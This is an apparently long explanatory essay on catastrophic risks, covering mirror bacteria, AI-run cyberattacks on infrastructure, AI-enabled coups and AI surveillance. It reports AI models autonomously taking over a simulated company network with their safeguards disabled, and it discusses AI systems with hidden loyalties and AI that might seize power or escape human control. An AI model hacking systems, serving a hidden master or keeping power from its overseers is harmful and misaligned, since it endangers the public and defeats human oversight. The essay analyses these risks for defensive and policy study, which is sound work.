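Researchers gave up unusually little by deciding not to build mirror bacteria. The bacteria might have made drugs and research materials, but chemists can make these in other ways. Suppose someone gives the worst case only a one in a thousand chance if people go ahead, and thinks it would kill a tenth of humanity. The expected loss is still about 800,000 lives, which is a great deal to risk for a more convenient way to make these products. This also answers part of Zhu's complaint about endless precaution, because the same calculation gives a different result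 for research with large benefits, including much of the work on mirror molecules. The small size of the field also helped. The people most likely to build the organism could meet in one room, and no company depended on it for revenue. According to an article in Think Global Health, everyone known to have been pursuing it has stopped.

Publicizing the danger created its own risk, and it can't be undone if the warning turns out to have been a mistake. An extremist who had never heard of mirror life can now read about it in popular magazines, and a public report that examines whether something is feasible may help such a reader more than one that only describes the harm. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38, has said that a sufficiently "mischievous" person could already make a start from published work.

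The alternative was to warn a few funders and governments privately. That might have stopped the existing grants, but researchers elsewhere could have started the same attractive project without knowing why others had dropped it. Secrecy would also have excluded critics such as Zhu, and outsiders would have had to take the danger on trust, as they must when specialists say they have unpublished reasons to fear engineered pandemics. Publishing was probably right, because the idea was already public, the people most likely to act on it would listen to a warning, and nobody could build the organism soon. If a small group had been able to build it in 2024, publishing the same article would have been much harder to defend, and private briefings might have had to suffice.

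## AI-run cyberattacks on essential services in 2026

People are already using AI to break into computer systems. In the autumn of 2026, British and American officials reported more of these attacks, including some on critical infrastructure, the systems that provide power, water, payments, healthcare and other essential services. The damage so far is nowhere near a global catastrophe. Whether such attacks could destroy most of what people value depends mainly on what would happen in the weeks after essential services failed.

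### What officials reported

On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The NCSC said that AI let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently but did not give them new kinds of attack (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It thought that good ordinary security could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last.

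Official statements seem to lag behind events. On 3 November, Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September.

The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, and describes the danger mainly as breached systems and stolen data. Another American agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on governments and infrastructure operators that involved automated AI tools.

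States were already attacking infrastructure. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers' work, though the agency doesn't expect it to change what they want.

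### The test of two OpenAI models

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how quickly AI's ability to attack is growing. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

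GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network only in April.

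The conditions of the test favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Real companies have staff who can notice an intruder and cut off access, so the result doesn't show that the models could take over a company that was defending itself.

A company network also differs from a power station, but there is some separate evidence about industrial systems. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This was also only a simulation, and a model that takes over a real control system would still have to cause damage that engineers can't quickly reverse.

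The low cost may matter more than the perfect score, because many more people can attempt an attack if it costs a few hundred dollars and no longer takes a skilled team. OpenAI restricts what the public can do with its models. But if downloadable models stay as close behind the leading ones as the institute has estimated, similar abilities could be available without working safeguards by the summer of 2027.

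### From an outage to a catastrophe

A cyberattack would become an existential catastrophe only if an essential service failed, the failure spread, public order broke down, and people could not restore what they had lost. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar sequence and insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

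Attackers can interrupt essential services. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment by hand, but some control systems took months to repair. In 2021 the operator of a major American fuel pipeline shut it for several days because of an attack, and panic buying emptied many filling stations. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations.

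Failures can also spread far through shared systems. In 2017 malicious software aimed at Ukraine reached companies around the world within hours and caused about $10 billion in damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. That was an accident, but it showed how many organisations can depend on a single supplier.

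Physical networks have more points where a failure can be stopped from spreading. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, again not because of an attack, their connections to the rest of Europe switched off automatically, and nearly all of France kept its power. Almost everyone in Spain and Portugal had electricity again by the next morning.

The evidence on public order is mixed but fairly encouraging. During a blackout in New York in 1977, people looted shops and set fires, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. A much larger blackout in 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but New York stayed mostly calm. Both blackouts were short. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes had no power for almost a year. Researchers estimated that nearly 3,000 more people died in the following months than would have otherwise, yet the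 island's government continued to function. However, the island received food, fuel and engineers from the mainland, and such help might not be available if every region lost power at once.

A permanent failure to restore services has no precedent. Ukrainian engineers have kept repairing their power grid through years of missile attacks, which do far more physical damage than most cyberattacks. But in February 2021 the Texas grid came within about five minutes of a complete collapse that could have left people without power for weeks. And the shipping company Maersk was able to rebuild its computer network in about ten days after the 2017 attack partly because a power cut in Ghana had happened to protect one copy of essential data.

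Past events therefore provide good evidence about the early steps but very little about the last, which determines whether the damage is permanent. A blackout lasting months across several continents might kill millions of people, because pumps, refrigerators and hospitals would stop working. That many deaths would make it a global catastrophe. Nothing comparable has happened, so there is little basis for confidence either way.

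### Why most analysts see a risk factor

Most analysts of existential risk regard cyberattacks as what Toby Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and not as an existential catastrophe in themselves. An attack on computers would leave most farms, mines, roads and books intact, and nearly everyone who knows how to use them would survive. Engineers can restore software from copies, run some equipment by hand and replace what has broken. Some large parts take a year or more to supply, which could delay recovery but is unlikely to prevent it. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and a worldwide blackout would change their lives much less than those of people in modern cities.

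The damage from past cyberattacks has fallen far short of a global catastrophe. The law firm Slaughter and May cites an estimate that a 2025 attack cost the British retailer Marks and Spencer more than £300 million, or about $400 million. It would take roughly 25,000 attacks of that size to do the $10 trillion of damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe. The 2017 attack usually described as the costliest so far did $10 billion of damage, an amount they consider too small to qualify.

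Most attackers also have reasons to limit the damage. Criminals who demand a ransom need a working payment system to collect it. Governments need banks, trade and communications, and an attack they launch may spread back to their own country. Someone who wanted to end civilisation would have no such reasons, but would have to defeat a great many separate organisations and keep them from recovering.

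A simple formula gives the size of a risk factor. Suppose A is a massive attack on essential services in the next ten years and E is an existential catastrophe in the same period. The amount that A adds to the risk is

P(A) × [P(E if A happens) − P(E if A does not happen)].

To use invented numbers, suppose an AI-run cyberattack on essential services has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that civilisation never recovers from the outage itself, which adds one in a million to the total risk. If the attack also raises the risk from everything else, such as war and engineered disease, from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, that adds 10 per cent of half a percentage point, or 1 in 2,000. On these numbers, the indirect risk is 500 times the direct risk, so counting only the direct risk would miss almost all of the danger.

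A massive cyberattack is most likely during a war between great powers, which would be dangerous anyway. An estimate of the attack's risk should therefore include only how much worse it would make that war. Comparing wartime with peacetime would count the war's own risks as effects of the attack.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from risk factors. This calculation also partly addresses this objection, because it adds both to the same total and so doesn't need a sharp line between them. But nobody knows how to measure the half a percentage point that dominates the result.

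### Simultaneous failures, AI repairs and war

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions share the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. That would weaken the reassuring view, which relies heavily on the fact that some part of the world has always stayed intact and able to help. Suppose power, payments and water each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If all three rely on one supplier that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing them all down, a joint failure is at least a thousand times more likely, even if each service's own chance of failing is still 1 in 100.

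AI could let a small group attack thousands of organisations at once, whereas human attackers would have to choose among targets. Repair crews couldn't reach every site at once, and they need fuel, telephones and pay, so a failure in one service could delay repairs to the others.

Repairs could also come to depend on AI. If companies let AI run their networks and lose the staff who understand them, an attack that disabled the AI or made it untrustworthy would take away both the service and the means of restoring it. However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A single bad change by a defender's AI may cause an outage, while an attacker's AI can fail a hundred times with little consequence.

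That disadvantage may not last, because AI also helps defenders find flaws. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month of 2026. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so defenders could eventually gain more than attackers do. But operators still have to install the repairs, and power and water companies often keep equipment for decades and can't easily stop it for an update.

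A military crisis is the most worrying case, because many of the usual restraints would weaken. A government that expects a missile attack may care little about disrupting trade. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them in a conflict, but China denied this. A government under cyberattack could also mistake blackouts and failed communications for preparations for a nuclear strike, especially if they affected its nuclear command systems. A cyberattack could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe even if it did no permanent damage.

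Leaders might not know whether an attack had taken place. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, outages affected Microsoft's services and several American agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture also reported a security incident. Investigators can spend days in peacetime determining whether an outage was an attack, but during a nuclear crisis they might have only minutes.

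### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

A flaw in cryptography could affect many services at once, because banks, hospitals and governments rely on much the same mathematical methods to keep messages secret and check whom their computers are dealing with. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

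The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The findings do not affect the US government's newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

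*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) treats the companies' statement as strong evidence that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the statement. The companies have an interest in avoiding panic, and their decision to speed up their own move suggests that they take the problem seriously. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same, and the companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

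Keeping the details secret is easier to justify here than it would have been for mirror life, which nobody could yet build. An attacker who learned how to exploit a weakness in cryptography might be able to use it immediately, and a hospital can replace its old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it. Rivals still learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Withholding the details gives defenders time, but how much that helps depends on whether the slowest hospitals, banks and water companies make the change before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

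## A small group using AI to seize power

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptographic findings so that fewer people could misuse them. But restricting access to a powerful ability gives those who keep it an advantage over everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. If the group went on to rule the whole world permanently and badly, that could be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

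### Why seizing power has taken many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader disables the courts, the legislature and other checks on their power, usually gradually. Both depend on many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running.

Any of the people whose cooperation a group needs to seize power can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's transport, water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

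A coup can begin with only a small part of the army. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book about how military coups succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win, and a minority can prevail if everyone else believes it has already won. But the new rulers still need the rest of society afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread.

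People don't always refuse to take part in a coup. According to Chin, the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule, six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups around the world between 1950 and 2010. Militaries rarely attempt coups in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

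### What AI could change

A ruler who could replace people with machines would need far less cooperation. Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

An obedient AI workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a country that fears war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a threat from abroad would make it harder to insist on careful testing. Specifying what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis,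 when authorities disagree about what the law requires, is also difficult.

Davidson told AXRP that a president with a personally loyal robot army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident its text forbids one. Obedient AI in government offices could help a leader watch opponents and enforce laws selectively against them. Strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Kapp would have been much harder to remove if machines he controlled had run Berlin's trams and power stations.

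AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, serving one person's interests while appearing to serve the institution that uses them.

Exclusive access matters because many groups with similar AI could keep one another in check, while one group with much better AI might overpower the rest. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise. The first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow within each project, because AI could replace the human researchers who now need the best models for their work, and executives and senior officials could demand unrestricted use for themselves.

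AI development is already concentrated in a few companies. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. It reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The hardware comes from even fewer suppliers. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

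These figures don't show that any one project is getting further ahead of the others. Three competing companies are much safer than one dominant one, and a firm that sells chips doesn't control what its customers do with them. But a government that wanted to control all the leading American projects would have only a few companies to deal with. Rapid progress also makes any lead more valuable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

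### Who might try, and where

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The head of a company may have the best access to AI, while a president or general has legal authority over armed forces. Davidson thinks a president could take many of the necessary steps openly and claim a legitimate reason for each, whereas a company's leader would have to act in secret and could be caught.

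The report considers established democracies at risk because AI could replace the people who protect them from military coups. Elected leaders can also weaken a democracy from within, as Davidson thinks has happened in Venezuela and Hungary. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because there is more than one route to a coup.

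Davidson considers the risk greater in China and Russia, where leaders already face fewer checks. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* argues instead that the first cases will come in countries that use advanced AI without producing it, because the safeguards that protect people in the producing countries don't cover people in the countries that only use it. As a precedent, it cites the United Fruit Company, an American business whose landholdings in Guatemala contributed to a seizure of power there. Such a coup would be a disaster for the country but very unlikely to decide humanity's future, whereas a coup in the country with the strongest AI could have much greater consequences.

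Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as a more important danger than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, largely because many people want more power and hardly anyone wants everybody dead. Some of the people who want more power already run governments and AI companies, a position Aum Shinrikyo never had. But wanting more power is very different from being willing to overthrow a constitution, and most presidents and chief executives never attempt it.

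### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends measures for both AI companies and governments.

| Purpose | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for using AI | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups; write similar limits into government contracts | Forbid partisan use of government AI; let no one person command enough military AI for a coup |
| Enforce the rules | Have independent groups test the safeguards; audit models for hidden loyalties; apply security rules to senior executives too | Require these measures through laws and contracts; buy military AI from several independent providers |
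| Spread power | Disclose what models can do and how the company uses its computing power; share access with several independent bodies | Give legislators and outside experts oversight; protect whistleblowers; avoid a single national AI project unless other risks require it |

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. Forethought replies that the leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. It also expects that many would-be rulers would attempt a coup only if it looked easy. Even powerful people have reason to support the safeguards now, because no leader can be sure of ending up in control.

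Sharing access conflicts with the measures against attacks by small groups, because those measures work best when few people have dangerous abilities. To reduce this conflict, Forethought would widely share AI that is good at planning and strategy, give hacking tools first to those who defend essential systems, and keep weapons research restricted but supervised by several government bodies. Some conflict would remain, because each additional body with access is another place from which a dangerous system could leak.

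Government control of AI could raise or lower the risk of a small group seizing power. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Concentrating the strongest AI in one place would make it more likely that a small group gets exclusive access to it. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed national project could be safer than the weak controls that existed when he spoke, but he would prefer several regulated projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, and has suggested joint governance over sole government control (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). That could spread power between companies and the state, though ABC News raises the question of what the companies stand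 to gain by shaping their own regulation (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

A rule that humans must take part in military decisions, such as the one Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on, would not be enough to prevent a coup, because a president who personally commanded an army of robots would be following it. To preserve the check that human soldiers provide, a rule would have to require the consent of many people who were free to refuse.

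### From a coup to an existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from a concentration of power has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. For a coup to become an existential catastrophe, the group would have to win, extend its power over the world or hold off every rival, keep that power, and use it badly.

The argument that a group could win depends on abilities that were far beyond AI when Forethought published its report. AI has since improved quickly in at least one of them, hacking, as two OpenAI models showed on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Replacing an army is much harder. Davidson expects military forces to use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and thinks it might be very difficult for one company to control them all.

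Next, the group would have to deal with other countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a modest lead might turn into dominance. Suppose two countries follow the same economic growth path, but one is a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is twice as large as the follower's. If AI speeds up growth until output doubles every three months, the same lead makes the leader's economy 16 times as large, and if output doubles every month, about 4,000 times. The calculation assumes that growth can become that fast and that the follower can't catch up by copying, buying or stealing the leader's technology.

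The leading country might not have to wait for its economy to outgrow the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that a country with superintelligent AI might gain enough advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force. Davidson thinks a dictator would be more likely to try this than a democracy in which many groups share power and some have friendly ties abroad. He also expects American companies competing for customers would sell AI to the rest of the world more cheaply than a dictator who controlled all those companies.

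The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the world, and the Soviet Union then built its own. This is some reason to doubt that a small group with powerful AI would take over the world. A dictator might act differently from an elected government, but would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The group would have to disarm those countries, deter them or make a deal with them. If it held only its own territory, that would not be an existential catastrophe as long as free societies elsewhere could still achieve most of humanity's potential.

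To keep power, the regime would have to survive revolts, mistakes and the death of its founder. Forethought argues that AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future, though whether such rule could really last is an open question. AI that makes it possible to seize power suddenly would also make it possible to take it from the new rulers, in what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls "snap coups". One ruler after another might fall this way without the public ever regaining control.

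Finally, the rulers would have to use their power badly. There are good reasons to expect this. People who overthrow a government by force are probably more ruthless than average, and soldiers and officials could no longer stop an atrocity by refusing to take part. But a ruler with enormous wealth could make everyone prosperous at little personal cost, and might consult others or eventually restore self-government. Even a well-meaning ruler could cause a great loss by making mistaken values permanent.

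As with pandemics, the chances of the successive steps multiply. Multiplying Davidson's 10 per cent for a coup in the United States by an invented 50 per cent for each of the three later steps gives 1 in 80. With 10 per cent for each later step, the result is 1 in 10,000. The later steps therefore matter at least as much as the coup, and there is less evidence about them.

### Rivals, institutions and AI that refuses

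Competing AI projects could prevent a coup by balancing one another. Davidson suggests that each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, or that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut the robot down. This would be a strong defence against the head of a single company but a weaker one against a head of state, because all the companies might supply the same government, and any company that refused to help could lose its contracts or face new laws.

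Courts, legislatures, journalists and the armed forces would also react. Military buyers already worry about foreign spies, so they have reason to examine AI systems carefully, and employees who learned of a plot could report it. These institutions have stopped would-be autocrats before. But they often need months to act, and an emergency might persuade them to approve systems that would later make them powerless. Their success would depend largely on noticing the danger while people still did most of the work.

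The AI might refuse to take part. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power fairly, remaining accountable and acting openly. The constitution forbids Claude outright from helping with the most severe and flagrant attempts.

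OpenAI's rules are less specific about coups. The red lines in its *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes, but don't mention coups by name. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI published principles that commit it to resisting such concentration.

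These rules could make a coup harder, but the companies wrote them and can change them. An article in Lawfare objects that a constitution normally protects the ruled by limiting a ruler's power, which Anthropic's does not set out to do. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that it doesn't say who must approve amendments. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it very unclear how Claude should act when the people directing it have no legitimate authority, for example because they stole the model. In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), but his statement doesn't bind a successor or a government that takes over the company.

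Refusal can also go too far. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. An army of machines that always upheld existing law might have crushed that rebellion, and could protect a bad regime that had written the laws. Davidson agreed that automating a government and its army would build in an answer to such questions, whether or not anyone had thought about them.

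A plotter would also have reason to hesitate because AI that helped to seize power might keep that power for itself. An executive who doubts that the company's systems are truly obedient should be reluctant to give them control of an army. Davidson thinks this offers some protection, but not much, because companies confident enough to sell their AI widely may also be confident enough to use it in a coup.

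### A human ruler compared with extinction

Some people consider a human dictator less dangerous than AI that escapes human control. A human ruler would probably keep other people alive and share at least some of their values. Suppose permanent rule by one person would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover would look like an improvement if the takeover was otherwise more than 10 per cent likely. On those numbers, the coup would not be an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's value would survive.

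That conclusion depends heavily on both assumptions. A coup might end the race between companies in one country but leave a dangerous race between countries. It could also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to give AI control of weapons while keeping out the people who might supervise it. And nobody knows that a dictator would waste only 10 per cent of the future. Someone with unlimited power and no one to refuse an order could waste nearly all of it or cause enormous suffering.

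## A surveillance state that never ends

A group that seized power with AI would still have to keep it, and no tyranny so far has lasted forever. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. While an authoritarian regime mainly wants obedience, a totalitarian one also tries to change how people think and live, using terror, propaganda and control of the economy. Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime ruled nearly the whole world and had some way of lasting that twentieth-century tyrannies lacked.

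### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived because of the system itself or because of luck. He concluded that luck had a lot to do with it.

Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, although his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their successors then softened the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had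 broken up.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. He rejects the common Western view that they changed because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons, as North Korea does, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world and falls behind its rivals, who may eventually be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.

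| Weakness | Example | What Caplan thought might remove it | What advanced AI might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Stalin, Mao | Medicine that greatly extends life | AI that carries on the ruler's goals |
| Leaders stop believing | Gorbachev | Brain scans or genetic tests that exclude sceptics; drugs that make people docile | AI officials in place of human ones |
| Freer neighbours do better | Soviet officials who saw the West | A world with no free countries | Rapid growth without foreign ideas |
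| Other countries win a war | Nazi Germany | A single world government | An overwhelming military lead |

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make much difference. Totalitarian regimes were already very good at suppressing dissent, and after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand a year. Members of the ruling party who had kept their doubts quiet ended the system, and street cameras don't reveal private doubts.

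World government worried him far more, because it would remove both the freer neighbours and the foreign armies. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. Technology changes the 5 per cent estimate much less. Cheap genetic screening for personality would raise it to 10 per cent under heavy government regulation, and lower it to 3 per cent if parents kept control.

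These are guesses, as Caplan says, but they are consistent with one another. They imply at most a one in five chance that the world becomes a single country. They rest on little historical evidence, because there were only a few large totalitarian regimes, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation.

### From decades to forever

Barbara Geddes and other political scientists have found that military governments since 1945 have typically lasted less than ten years, and governments run by a ruling party more than twenty. A few dictatorships have lasted much longer. The Soviet Communists held power for 74 years, the Chinese Communist Party has now ruled for 77, and the Kim family has run North Korea since 1948 and passed power on twice. Caplan thinks authoritarian governments are durable because many of them make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so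 citizens' knowledge of other countries does little to weaken these governments.

Even the longest of these is very short compared with a permanent regime. If a regime has the same chance h of falling every year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, a regime lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 600 million. If new technology cut the risk tenfold, to 0.2 per cent a year, the regime would have a 13.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but only about a one in 500 million chance of lasting ten thousand.

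A technology could therefore cause a disaster lasting several generations without making a regime anywhere near permanent. For a tyranny to last forever, its yearly risk of collapse has to fall almost to zero and stay there. The formula is too simple, since a regime that has survived its first few crises may be safer than a new one. But it separates the claim that AI will help dictators from the claim that AI will make a dictatorship last forever, which people often confuse. There is some evidence that AI will help dictators.

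### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

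The places that buy the most police AI are often the places with the most unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI works. The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether people in a particular city protest too, and the police can't control the weather. So the researchers could compare how strongly the same kind of weather affected unrest in places with more and less police AI.

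Protest-friendly weather had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in police AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made a detectable difference. After acquiring the technology, police forces hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks.

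Only the weather is random, not the purchases, so an unmeasured difference between cities could still explain part of the result. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result meets only a looser standard of statistical significance than researchers usually want. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. There seems to be no study yet of whether such systems help a regime last longer, which would take decades of data. And if Caplan is right, street protest did not end the worst regimes anyway.

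The study's second finding may matter more outside China. AI companies whose first police contract followed unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, much of it for ordinary commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression was helping to fund better technology, which other governments could then buy.

Eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, over $470 million of it in Nigeria, according to a count by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network reported in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). But spending is poor evidence that the systems work. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that security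 agencies often fail to share data with one another, and that nobody has properly verified what the systems can do. He was more worried by how quickly autocracies were learning methods of control from each other.

### Why the cameras fail

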